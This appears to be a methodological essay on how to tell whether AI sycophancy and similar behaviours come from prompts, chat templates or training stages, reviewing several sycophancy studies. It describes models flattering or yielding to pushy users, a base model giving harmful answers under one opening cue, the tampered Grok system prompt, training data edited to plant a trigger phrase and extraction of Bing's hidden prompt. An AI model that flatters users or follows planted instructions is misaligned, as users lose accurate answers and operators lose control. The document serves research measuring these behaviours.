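
Suppose a system prompt contains the sentence "You are a warm friend who makes the user feel heard", and an experimenter wants to know whether it leads the model to endorse users' mistakes. Deleting the sentence removes the request for warmth, but it also shortens the prompt and shifts everything after it. A better comparison replaces the sentence with a neutral one of about as many tokens, such as a sentence about the company's opening hours. To test the effect of a user's objection mid-conversation, the experimenter can similarly replace it with a turn that neither objects nor agrees. The experimenter should also inspect the full sequence of tokens that reaches the model, because some chat templates fill an empty system prompt with a default one and layout can affect answers.

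Showing that the meaning of a sentence in a prompt affects a model's behaviour takes more than one wording of that sentence. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, gave nine open-weight models the same situations under eight versions of the user's prompt. One version was neutral, six opened with an added line, such as a plea for reassurance or an expression of distress, and one ended with an instruction to judge independently. The team then reworded three of the added lines in two ways each and tested them on a subset of items. On statements that rested on an unsupported assumption, asking for reassurance raised agreement by 22.4 percentage points in the original wording and by an average of 19.8 in the paraphrases. Expressing distress lowered agreement by 0.8 points in the original wording and raised it by 1.4 in the paraphrases, so there is no good evidence that it mattered on this task.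 The neutral version had no filler line, so the prompts differed in length as well as in meaning.

Each question should appear under both prompts, with several sampled answers under each. Let $\hat q_{i1}$ and $\hat q_{i0}$ be the shares of $m$ answers to question $i$ that show the behaviour with and without the component. The estimated effect over $n$ questions, and its approximate sampling variance, are

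$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat q_{i1}-\hat q_{i0}\right), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta) \approx \frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{v}{nm}.$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true effect across questions, and $v$ is the average of $q_{i1}(1-q_{i1}) + q_{i0}(1-q_{i0})$, which measures the randomness of individual answers. With 200 questions, $\tau = 0.2$ and $v = 0.3$, the standard error is 4.1 points for one answer per prompt and 1.9 points for ten. Unlimited sampling would reduce it only to 1.4 points, and reducing it further requires more questions.

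Repeated sampling matters most for claims about individual questions. Huang and colleagues score a model's sensitivity on an item as the average difference between the yes-or-no labels of every pair of prompt versions. A model that agreed with a statement at random half the time, whatever the prompt, would have an expected score of 0.5, even though the prompts had no effect.

Removing prompt components one at a time can miss an effect. Suppose a request for warmth and a request to keep users satisfied each raise the rate of flattery from 10% to 40% alone, and the two together also give 40%. Deleting either one leaves the rate at 40%, so the experimenter would wrongly conclude that neither matters. A factorial design avoids this mistake by testing every combination, which takes four prompts for two components and eight for three.

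A well-run ablation identifies the average effect of a prompt component at one checkpoint, for the questions, surrounding prompt and sampling settings used. It can't show how the weights came to respond that way. If two developers arrived at identical weights, one by rewarding flattery and the other by accident, every ablation would give the same results for both. Wang and colleagues came close to demonstrating this when they edited training data to make "Think duck duck goose" work as a reasoning instruction. Ablating that phrase from the finished model's prompt would correctly measure its effect but wouldn't show that the training data had been edited.

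### System prompts and sycophancy in eight models

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight widely used models under different system prompts. Of the benchmark's 500 scenarios, 390 test sycophancy and 110 test whether the model acknowledges the feelings and circumstances the user has shared. In each scenario, a second language model plays a user who pushes for a particular answer over five messages. A third model grades the whole conversation, and its grades agreed with human labels about as well as human graders agreed with one another.

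The baseline system prompt describes a warm, witty "AI friend". The factual prompt asks for accuracy in a neutral tone and tells the model to hold its position unless it receives new evidence. The table gives the percentage of scenarios each model failed.

| Model | Sycophancy, baseline | Sycophancy, factual | Acknowledgement, baseline | Acknowledgement, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3 | 7.4 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
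| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4 | 7.4 | 5.5 | 41.8 |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1 | 16.2 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.8 | 7.2 | 0.9 | 25.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 26.2 | 0.8 | 26.4 | 40.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.7 | 22.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 15.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.2 | 7.3 | 1.8 | 12.8 |

Sycophancy fell in every model, by far more than chance could explain. Pulipaka and colleagues compared the prompts scenario by scenario with McNemar's test, which uses only the scenarios where the verdict changed. If the prompts were equivalent, about half of those changes would go each way. The team also ran 100 sycophancy scenarios three times on each of three models. Only 49–62% of scenarios received the same verdict every time, but each model's overall rate varied by only 3–5 points.

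It is harder to tell which part of the new prompt reduced sycophancy. The baseline prompt includes instructions to make users feel heard and validate their feelings, along with a warning against sycophantic flattery. Replacing it with the factual prompt removed instructions that may have encouraged agreement and added a rule against giving in. The team also tested two shorter accuracy prompts, of 60 and 164 words, on four models and 200 scenarios. Sycophancy still fell by at least 22 points each time, so the result doesn't depend on one wording. But Pulipaka and colleagues acknowledge that these prompts also removed the friendly persona and added an instruction to keep replies short. The prompts were also much shorter than the baseline, which was about 2,000 words long.

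A further prompt kept the factual prompt's core rules about evidence and pressure but restored a friendly tone and added guidance on recognising feelings. On the four models tested, sycophancy was 5–18 points higher than under the factual prompt, though still about half the baseline rate or less. Tone and the handling of feelings therefore seem to affect sycophancy even when the rules against yielding stay in place. A factorial test would measure the separate effects of the persona and the accuracy rules by including or omitting each, with neutral text in place of whatever is omitted.

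The simulated user reacts to what the model writes, so a firmer first reply can draw a different second message, after which the two conversations no longer contain the same text. The measured effect therefore includes the system prompt's influence on the user's behaviour. That is appropriate for predicting behaviour in deployment, but isolating the direct effect on the model's next reply requires replaying the same conversation under both prompts. This matters here because 94% of the sycophantic passages that the grader quoted came after the first reply.

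### Two inferences that fail

A behaviour that vanishes when the system prompt is removed may still depend on training. Suppose a base model endorses mistakes 5% of the time, with or without a friendly persona in its prompt. A developer fine-tunes it on conversations that all begin with that persona and in which the assistant always agrees. The tuned model now endorses mistakes 60% of the time with the persona and 5% without it. Both the training and the prompt were necessary for the increase, since the persona had no effect before fine-tuning. To find this out, the experimenter has to run the base model with the persona as well as ablate the prompt on the tuned model.

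An instruction can offset a tendency whatever its origin, so suppressing a behaviour with an instruction doesn't show that the behaviour was prompt-induced. Suppose training multiplies the odds of agreeing with a mistake by six, raising the rate from 10% to 40%, and an instruction then divides the odds by 12. The rate falls to about 5%. Without the training, the same instruction would have brought it below 1%, so the training still multiplies the odds by six even though the behaviour appears nearly gone. Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is "directly steerable" at the level of a system prompt, a claim about control that doesn't commit them to any view of its origin.

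How well an instruction works also depends on the weights. Switching to the factual prompt cut the odds of a sycophantic failure by a factor of about 5 in Kimi K3, 12 in GPT-6 Astra and 23 in Gemini 3.8 Flash. Weak suppression does not show that a behaviour came from training, either. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, the instruction to judge independently lowered agreement with unsupported statements by 19.6 points. When the models judged posters whom an online community had found to be in the wrong, it lowered the share of posters they sided with by only 4.2 points. The weights and the kind of instruction were the same in both cases, so the difference presumably reflects the tasks.

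### Prompting a base model until it shows the behaviour

The reverse design starts from a base model and changes its prompt until it behaves like the tuned one. If a base model flatters after reading "Flatter the user", the result shows only that it can follow, or continue, an explicit description. Reporting the best of hundreds of prompts also overstates the match, because some prompts score well by chance, unless the experimenter then tests that prompt on new questions. The design is most informative when the added text doesn't mention the behaviour, the experimenter chooses the text without using the test answers, and arbitrary text of the same length doesn't have the same effect.

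Wang and colleagues' two-token cues meet these conditions. The cue that raised the OLMo 3 base model's score slightly above that of its reinforcement-learned counterpart on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, also helped on other tasks. The team also found that "Alright" followed by a comma worked as a cue for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. Each model used the same cue on all the tasks below, which range from grade-school problems (GSM8K) through two competitions (AMC and AIME) to programming (HumanEval). The figures are percentages of single attempts that succeeded.

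| Task | OLMo 3 7B, no cue | OLMo 3 7B, cue | Qwen3-14B, no cue | Qwen3-14B, cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 72.2 | 86.6 |
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 84.4 | 94.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 46.1 | 72.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 10.1 | 30.0 |
| HumanEval | 50.2 | 69.8 | 86.3 | 82.6 |

The controls rule out several simple explanations for the cue's effect. With each of ten random openings, OLMo scored between 27% and 47% on MATH-500, compared with about 42% with no cue. Longer answers weren't enough to raise the score either, since some openings produced roughly twice as much text as the successful cue but led to lower scores than no cue. The team also chose the cue using 30 problems outside the test set.

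Eliciting a behaviour means making something the weights already produce more frequent, while creating one means making likely something that no reasonable prompt would have drawn out before. On MATH-500, the OLMo cue clearly elicits. The base model solved 94% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts without the cue, and 95% with it. The reinforcement-learned model's advantage on a single attempt therefore doesn't show that it acquired a new ability. The case is less clear for Qwen3-14B on AIME 2024, where the cue raised the share solved within 16 attempts from 38% to 62%. The model might still be able to solve a problem it failed 16 times, but the cue evidently did more there than make an already reliable model more consistent.

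The cue brought Qwen3-14B to the level of its reinforcement-learned counterpart on all four mathematics tasks, but a fixed opening doesn't always recover as much of the gain from training. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and a version they had trained with reinforcement learning. On 120 AIME problems, starting each response with "Alright" raised the base model's accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the way to the trained model's 19.3%. But they chose "Alright" because the trained model tended to use it. Wang and colleagues searched for a cue for the same base model and found "To determine" under one prompt and a line break followed by "To" under another, so a better opening may exist.

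Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write most of the response but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions made up about 4% of the text, yet accuracy rose to 18.4%, compared with 14.7% when the base model's first choice was used at such points. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a control for this kind of test. It reports that correcting 1–4% of tokens reproduced the trained model's accuracy, while substituting random alternatives from the base model's 20 most likely tokens did no better than the base model alone. These experiments locate the effect of training in a few token choices, but they don't show that a prompt could replace the training, because the trained model had to supply the choices at every step.

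One successful prompt is enough to prove that prompting can elicit the behaviour, but a failed search may only mean that the experimenter didn't try the right text. Wang and colleagues found no effective cue for Llama 3.1 8B among those they tested, so either none exists or they didn't test the right one.

Eliciting a behaviour with a prompt also reveals little about what the model does by default, since the same weights can often produce opposite behaviours. On 200 unsafe requests, the OLMo base model gave harmful responses 42.4% of the time when its response began with "Okay" and a comma, and 0.2% of the time when it began with a full stop, a paragraph break and "Okay". A researcher could make the base model appear reckless or cautious by choosing between these openings. Evidence about sycophancy before post-training therefore has to come from ordinary test prompts. Using such prompts,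 Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that every base model they tested deferred to a claim in the prompt.

### Grok's altered system prompt

In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions on X. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the bot's prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, which had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to a company statement reproduced by VentureBeat. The problem ended after a few hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

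If xAI ended the episode by restoring the earlier prompt, the sequence resembles a reversal design from psychology, in which a behaviour appears when a condition is introduced and disappears when it is withdrawn. This is better evidence than a single change, because an unrelated cause would have had to come and go at the same times. The speed also points to the prompt, since a company is unlikely to retrain a large model and then undo the retraining within hours. The prompt change is therefore a convincing cause of the outburst, but the account of what changed comes only from xAI, which published neither the rate of such answers nor a test in which only the prompt changed.

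The weights may still have played a part despite the reversal. An instruction about one political topic led Grok to bring it up in answers to questions on other subjects, and a different model given the same text might have kept it to relevant questions or ignored it. We also can't infer from the episode what political leanings Grok had acquired in training. Around the same time, Grok questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the altered prompt was responsible. The timing makes that plausible, but settling it would require asking the same question under both prompts.

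### When the system prompt is hidden

After the incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, a news report on the release, named xAI and Anthropic as two of the few major companies checked that did so at the time. For most commercial chatbots, an outsider sees the user's message and the answer but not the deployer's system prompt.

An outsider can still compare two user messages in a product whose system prompt is hidden. If the system prompt stays the same, the difference in answers is a real effect of the messages, given that prompt. But the outsider can't remove the prompt to find out whether the model would still give a flattering answer without it. Comparisons over time are weaker still, because a company can change the system prompt, the weights or both without announcing it. Sending the two kinds of message in random order over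 the same period protects the comparison between them from such changes, but it can't show whether the prompt or the weights made this month's answers differ from last month's.

Researchers using a developer interface can write their own system prompts, as Pulipaka and colleagues did. They tested the models under those prompts, however, and not the consumer products, which may add other instructions, tools or filters. Users have sometimes got a chatbot to reveal its hidden prompt, as they did with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, including its internal alias "Sydney". A prompt obtained this way may be incomplete or partly invented, and nobody outside the company can check it against the original.

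Someone who copied a published prompt exactly could still be missing the text that made the model agree with a particular user. For example, the baseline prompt in *FIGS* has placeholders for the user's biography, stored memories and recent conversations, which a commercial product would fill in differently for each person.

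## Prompt format and chat template as confounds

An experimenter can lay out the same prompt in different ways, such as by writing "Question:" or "QUESTION -", putting the answer options on one line or on four, and labelling them with letters or numbers. These choices don't change what the prompt asks, but they can change how often a model answers correctly or agrees with the user. The effect of a format often differs between checkpoints, so it doesn't cancel out when the experimenter subtracts one checkpoint's rate from another's. Base models and chat models also usually receive different formats. Experimenters can therefore mistake a format effect for an effect of training.

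A test of format must keep the meaning the same, but it is easy to change the meaning by accident. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, gave three chat models multiple-choice science questions together with a user's mistaken opinion. All three models gave way to the user on more questions when he described the wrong answer than when he named its letter. The user endorses the same option in both cases, but a description such as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars" also gives the model information about hydrogen, so part of the difference may come from content. Changing only the brackets around the letter would test format alone.

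### How large format effects are

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024) drew attention to the problem in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote a grammar that generates equivalent formats by varying separators, spacing, capital letters and the labels on answer options. Their FormatSpread procedure samples formats from the grammar and estimates the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy on a task. To save computation, it tests each format on small batches of questions and runs most of its tests on the formats that might still be the best or worst.

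The widest accuracy gap between prompt formats was 76 points, for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The median gap was much smaller, at 7.5 points with ten formats sampled per task. Gaps persisted in larger models, with more worked examples in the prompt, and after instruction tuning. A format's performance in one model correlated only weakly with its performance in another, which is a more serious problem for anyone comparing checkpoints. Giving two models the same format therefore does not ensure a fair comparison, because that format may suit one of them better.

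Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) objected in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. A program that accepts only "(B)" will mark "B, hydrogen" wrong, so a format that encourages the second style appears to lower accuracy. They tested seven models, including GPT and Gemini models, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. When they replaced rigid matching and probability-based scoring with a language model that judged whether the answer was right, scores varied much less between templates and the models' ranking became more consistent.

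This objection matters a great deal when one model is a base model, because base models are less likely to answer in the expected form. Strict scoring can then make learning to follow a format look like learning to answer correctly. Similarly, a sycophancy measure that counts the phrase "you're right" will miss a model that agrees by restating the user's claim. A language-model judge handles both cases better, but it may make more mistakes on a base model's rambling text than on tidy chat answers, so researchers need to check its agreement with human labels separately for each checkpoint.

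Training can reduce prompt sensitivity, but large differences between templates can remain. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four base models from the Llama and Qwen3 families on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from other kinds of task, using several templates for each. With every training method they tried, the gap between the best and worst template was still 40–57% of performance.

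The most reliable method, also one of the simplest, used a single template within each batch of training examples and different templates across batches. Sadrieh and Štefánik measured performance with Rouge-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference answer. In a Llama model with one billion weights, the score on the worst template was 0.363 with this method, compared with 0.210 after training on one template per dataset. Putting all the templates for an example into one batch worked less well, apparently because the updates from different templates conflicted. Their signs differed on 57–64% of the weights.

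Sadrieh and Štefánik also tried two methods that add a term to the loss. The first penalises differences between the model's output probabilities under two phrasings of a request, and the second makes its internal representations of equivalent prompts more similar. Neither reliably beat using one template per batch. The first method gave the Llama models the most consistent probabilities of any method on familiar tasks, but not on new ones. The second still worked on new tasks when the input included both the prompt and its answer, but it had little or no advantage when the input was the prompt alone, as it is before the model answers.

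The 40–57% figure probably overstates how much the substance of the answers varied. The templates differed in wording as well as layout, and Rouge-L gives a lower score to a correct answer phrased differently from the reference. The study also reports accuracy based on the probabilities a model assigns to the listed answers, with mostly similar conclusions, but Hua and colleagues criticise that kind of scoring too. Whatever the exact size of the gap, the most important finding here is that the choice of training templates changes how sensitive a model is to its prompt, so two checkpoints with different training can easily differ in that sensitivity.

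### Sampling formats

Suppose an experimenter measures how often a base model and a tuned model agree with mistaken users under two prompt formats that seem equally reasonable. The rates are invented.

| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 60% |
| Tuned model | 45% | 50% |

Training appears to have made the model 15 points more sycophantic under format A and 10 points less sycophantic under format B. An experimenter who tests the base model in format A and the tuned model in format B will report a rise of 20 points. Swapping the formats gives a fall of 15 points.

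The remedy is to treat the format as something to sample, as one samples questions. Before looking at any results, the experimenter defines a set of plausible formats, draws some at random, and runs both checkpoints on the same questions under each of them. The rate for checkpoint $c$ under format $f$ then splits into four parts,

$$q_{cf} = \mu + C_c + F_f + I_{cf},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $C_c$ is the average effect of the checkpoint, $F_f$ is the average effect of the format, and $I_{cf}$ is whatever is specific to that checkpoint under that format. In the example, $\mu$ is 46.25%, the checkpoint effects are ±1.25 points, the format effects are ±8.75 and the interactions are ±6.25. Squaring these gives the shares of the variance among the four rates: 1.3% for the checkpoint, 65.3% for the format and 33.3% for the interaction. On average, training raised agreement by only 2.5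 points. Two formats are too few to say anything about formats in general, so these shares describe the table and nothing more.

With more formats, the experimenter can estimate how precise the average is. Let $D_f$ be the tuned model's rate minus the base model's under format $f$. The format's average effect drops out of this difference, but the interaction stays in. For $k$ formats and $n$ questions, with one answer from each checkpoint to each question under each format, the variance of the mean difference is approximately

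$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar D) \approx \frac{\sigma_D^2}{k} + \frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{v}{nk}.$$

Here $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance of the true training effect across formats, $\tau^2$ is its variance across questions, and $v$ is the remaining variance of a single comparison. With $\sigma_D = 0.12$, $\tau = 0.3$, $v = 0.4$ and 500 questions, the result from one format estimates the average training effect across formats with a standard error of 12.4 points. Doubling the number of questions reduces the standard error only to 12.2 points, whereas using ten formats reduces it to 4.1 and using forty reduces it to 2.4.

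The range from best to worst format is a poor summary by itself, because it tends to widen as the experimenter samples more formats and it includes chance variation. If a model answered 500 questions by tossing a fair coin, its best and worst scores under ten formats would differ by about 7 points on average, even though format had no effect. Reporting the whole distribution of $D_f$ is more informative, including the share of formats under which the tuned model's rate was higher. A rise under 19 of 20 formats is good evidence of the effect's direction, even if its size varies a lot.

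The average also depends on which formats the experimenter included. The rate under a product's own format is the relevant figure for predicting what that product's users will see, and averaging in other formats would make the prediction less accurate. But a result that holds under one format isn't enough to support a general claim that training made a model more sycophantic.

### Why the chat template is the hardest case

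Random sampling works when the formats are interchangeable, but a chat template isn't interchangeable with plain text. Post-training teaches a chat model to answer after the template's special tokens. A base model may never have been trained on those tokens, in which case their embeddings are still close to their random initial values. Base models whose mid-training included a chat format, such as SmolLM3's, are better prepared for the template.

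Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, used different prompt formats when they compared the base and chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B. They were studying the chat model's tendency to bring up philosophy when asked open-ended questions about itself, such as what fascinates it. The base model produced gibberish with the chat template, so they gave it plain text that began "Answer the following question" and kept the template for the chat model. The word "experience" appeared in 15% of the base model's answers and 35% of the chat model's, and "philosophy" appeared in under 9% and 34%, respectively.

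These figures are consistent with post-training amplifying an existing habit, but Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen acknowledge that the comparison conflates post-training with the handling of the template. They suggest, but did not try, giving the base model a few worked examples in a matching format. Running the chat model on the plain-text prompts would also have shown how much of the philosophy remained without the template.

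*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026), a study of how models talk about themselves, included that condition. It tested eight pairs of base and chat models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with one to nine billion weights. The base models received plain text, and the chat models received the same questions both as plain text and inside their templates. A language model then judged whether each answer contained a disclaimer ("As an AI, I don't have feelings") or an experiential claim ("I feel", "I wonder"). The table gives averages for ten questions that invite a model to describe itself, each of which every model answered ten times.

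| | Disclaimers | Experiential claims |
|---|---|---|
| Base models, plain text | 12% | 5.5% |
| Chat models, plain text | 36% | 15% |
| Chat models, chat template | 53% | 1% |

Researchers often compare the top and bottom rows, giving each model its usual format. In that comparison, post-training raised disclaimers by 41 points and nearly eliminated experiential claims. When both models received plain text, post-training raised disclaimers by 24 points and experiential claims from 5.5% to 15%. The apparent effect of training on experiential claims therefore reverses depending on the format, as in the invented example. Ten questions are too few to estimate the exact sizes reliably, but the template raised disclaimers and lowered experiential claims in all eight chat models.

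The design doesn't include base models run with a chat template, so it can't show whether the template's effect depends on post-training. Some of these models might produce only gibberish in that condition. The template can also change the prompt's content. Qwen 2.5 models make up three of the eight pairs, and when the user supplies no system prompt, their standard template adds one that names the model and its maker. That text could cause disclaimers by itself. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 2's template adds no system prompt, and Maczan still found disclaimers in 75% of the Gemma chat model's answers with the template and 52% without it.

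For three of the chat models, Maczan took the difference between a model's average internal activity when it was disclaiming and when it wasn't, then added that difference while the model answered in plain text. In Llama 3.1 8B this raised disclaimers from 33% to 53%, compared with 52% with the template, and the other two models also reached or passed their template levels. The tendency to disclaim is therefore present in the weights, and the template seems to bring it out. The evidence is weaker for the Qwen model, where adding a random vector of the same size lowered disclaimers by 25 points.

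The 17-point difference between the last two rows may still depend on training, because a template's effect, like that of Wang and colleagues' "Okay" cue, can come from what the model learned earlier.

Templates also affect how varied a model's answers are. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) found that role markers and special tokens made a model's outputs more alike in story completion and other open-ended writing. Sampling at a high temperature did not restore the variety, and minimal formatting gave the most varied text. When they fine-tuned the same model with several formats, a mismatch between the training and test formats hurt performance on mathematics and instruction-following but made little difference on tests of factual knowledge.

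Claims that post-training reduces variety usually rest on comparing a base model in plain text with a chat model in its template. The results of Yun and colleagues suggest that some of this loss would disappear if the chat model were also tested in plain text. They also show that removing the template can make the model worse at some tasks, since some abilities depend on the familiar format.

### Matching the inputs of base and tuned models

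The simplest remedy is to give every checkpoint the same plain text, with labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:" and no special tokens. The inputs are then identical, so any difference in the outputs comes from the weights. But the tuned model was trained on a different format, so the comparison can miss behaviour that the template would bring out. For the disclaimers in Maczan's study, plain text captured only 24 of the 41 points. Plain text can also make a model treat the request as a different task. When asked without its template what it feels like to be itself, the Gemma chat model wrote of "a ceaseless river of data flowing through me", which reads more like the start of a poem than a reply to a user.

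The labels also carry meaning. Web text contains many transcripts in which a speaker labelled "Assistant" is helpful, so the label leads a base model to predict a helpful speaker. "Question:" and "Answer:" suggest an exam or a reference page, where flattery is rare. An experimenter who uses plain labels should therefore sample several sets. Using the chat template for every checkpoint would match the inputs equally well, but it would disadvantage any base model that never learned to read the template.

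As a compromise, researchers can match the wording and leave the template in place. Chen and colleagues did this to test whether the internal mechanism behind agreement exists before post-training. They had already located two groups of attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. One group picks up the opinion stated in the prompt, and the other retrieves the answer. To measure a head's effect, they took a run with the opinion, replaced that head's output with its output from a run without the opinion, and recorded how far the model's preference moved back toward the correct answer (0 for no movement, 1 for complete recovery).

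The researchers' usual prompt was "I believe the answer is (B)". Using it with the base model assumes that the model takes "I" to mean a user it is answering, a convention the researchers attribute to post-training. They therefore gave both Llama 3.1 8B checkpoints the bare statement "The answer is (B)", as plain text for the base model and inside the chat template for the tuned one. The ten strongest opinion heads in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. The averages for the answer-retrieval heads were nearly equal (0.118 and 0.117).

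Chen and colleagues conclude that post-training amplified the heads that carry an opinion and left answer retrieval almost untouched. A chat template that disturbed the whole computation would probably have changed the retrieval heads too. But the template could still have affected the opinion heads specifically, because it presents "The answer is (B)" as a user's claim rather than as part of a document the model is continuing. Running the tuned model again without its template would separate the effect of training from that of the template.

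The matched wording introduces its own problem by removing the person whose opinion is at stake. A base model that reads "The answer is (B)" and then completes "The answer is (" with "B" may be staying consistent with the text, which isn't quite the same as deferring to a user. The comparison also covers only questions on which a stated wrong answer swayed both checkpoints, so it measures how strongly the heads act in those cases, not how often each model is swayed.

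Few-shot prompts use worked examples to show a base model what kind of answer is wanted. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how similar different models' answers are. They gave the base models behind OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 three example questions with answers, either with formatting marks such as bold type and lists or with the same content unformatted. A filter then discarded answers that were irrelevant, unfinished or full of stray text. It removed 24% of the OLMo 3 base model's answers when the examples were unformatted and 9% when they were formatted, compared with 1.5% of the final chat model's answers. For Tülu 3's base model, the figures were 18% and 9%.

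Discarding answers at such different rates can bias a comparison. Suppose a behaviour appears in 20% of the answers that survive the filter. If the filter removed 24% of all answers, the true rate across the full set could be anywhere from 15% to 39%, depending on how many of the discarded answers showed the behaviour. If it removed 1.5%, the true rate must be between about 20% and 21%. Keeping every answer isn't clearly better, since an unfinished or garbled reply contains neither flattery nor correction.

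The examples can also influence the behaviour the experimenter wants to measure. If none of the three example answers opens with "Great question!", the base model will probably rarely open that way, and the habit will seem to begin with SFT. In a test of sycophancy, an example in which the assistant corrects a user would make the model agree less often, and one in which the assistant agrees would make it agree more often. Examples without user opinions are safer, though they still demonstrate a tone.

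How much the examples help depends on the model. In the experiments by Sadrieh and Štefánik, the Qwen3-8B base model scored 0.434 without examples and 0.660 with four, while the same model after ordinary instruction tuning scored 0.634 without examples. Tuning looks like a large gain or a slight loss, depending on which prompt the base model received. The one-billion-weight Llama base model only improved from 0.051 to 0.192 with examples, far below the 0.479 it reached after tuning. These scores are consistent with two explanations: the examples may have failed to convey the task to this small model, or tuning may have taught it more than the task format.

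Since the remedies distort the comparison in different ways, using several gives a better idea of what training changed. An experimenter could run the base model with plain labels and with both kinds of examples, and the tuned model with plain labels and with its template. If the tuned model agrees with mistaken users more often than the base model in every pairing, the choice among those formats can't explain the direction of the difference. If the direction varies, the experimenter should report a training effect for each format instead of a single figure.

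Comparisons that begin after SFT avoid much of the difficulty because all the later checkpoints can process a chat template. Qiu and colleagues therefore treat the base models as a reference and draw their conclusions about training stages from the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints. This means they can't measure what SFT itself changed, and the checkpoints may still respond differently to the shared template.

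## Comparing base, fine-tuned and reinforcement-learned checkpoints

Researchers can look for the stage at which a behaviour enters a model by giving the same test to every checkpoint the developer saved. Let $w_0$ be the base model, $w_1$ the SFT checkpoint, $w_2$ the checkpoint after preference optimisation and $w_3$ the final model. Under a fixed prompt $p$, the total drift is the sum of the changes at each stage:

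$$Y(w_3,p)-Y(w_0,p) = \big[Y(w_1,p)-Y(w_0,p)\big] + \big[Y(w_2,p)-Y(w_1,p)\big] + \big[Y(w_3,p)-Y(w_2,p)\big].$$

Each bracket gives the effect of everything the developer changed in one stage, given the earlier stages. DPO may add little flattery to an SFT checkpoint that already flatters most users, yet add a lot if the developer applies it directly to the base model. A small change at the DPO stage therefore shows only that this run added little flattery to its starting checkpoint, and DPO might still produce flattery from a different one.

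A stage also changes the data and the objective together, as when a developer moves from SFT to DPO. Suppose flattery rises from 20% to 35% in the DPO stage. The chosen answers may have been more flattering than the SFT answers, in which case imitating them would have had the same effect. Or they may have been no more flattering than the SFT answers but slightly more flattering than the rejected ones, a difference that DPO can amplify but SFT doesn't use. Both explanations could produce identical checkpoints, so telling them apart takes another training run, such as SFT on the chosen answers from the same starting checkpoint. If flattery also reached 35% in that run, the text of the chosen answers would be enough to explain the rise. If it stayed near 20%, the explanation would have to involve the rejected answers or the loss.

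Comparing two checkpoints isolates a training stage only if no other stage lies between them. Huang and Cai (2026) point out in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* that OLMo 3's chat model, Instruct, began its SFT from the SFT checkpoint of the family's reasoning model, Think. Comparing the base model with the Instruct SFT checkpoint therefore covers two rounds of SFT. In SmolLM3, Yang and colleagues found that the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers fell from 65.9% before reasoning mid-training to 24.5% after it, then rose to 53.4% after SFT. Without the middle checkpoint, these changes would look like a single modest decline. Blending weights at the end of the pipeline lowered the rate by 5.4 points without any further training.

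### The dispute over where sycophancy begins

Checkpoint comparisons matter because researchers have disagreed for years about which training stage makes models sycophantic. Yao and colleagues trace the disagreement to early measurements. In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported that large pretrained models already agreed with a user's stated opinion, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, a writer known as nostalgebraist reran the questions about language research on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy, but OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user. The same year, Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in Google's larger PaLM base models and more of it after instruction tuning.

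Many researchers nevertheless came to blame preference training for sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues had shown in 2023 that people and reward models sometimes prefer a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one, which suggested how preference training could cause it. Three studies from 2026 tested this explanation on open checkpoints and reached different conclusions, partly because they measured different things.

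### Three pipelines and three benchmarks

Yang and colleagues tested SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 at each training stage with three existing benchmarks. The first, SycEval, used 500 mathematical and 500 medical questions. GPT-5.5 wrote objections to each answer at four levels: a plain contradiction, a claim of expertise, an argument, and an invented citation. The score is the share of cases in which the model changed a correct answer to an incorrect one.

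In the second test, the Perez benchmark, a user describes his beliefs before asking the model to take a side. Each checkpoint answered every item three times. A score of 50% is neutral, meaning the model sides with the user as often as against him.

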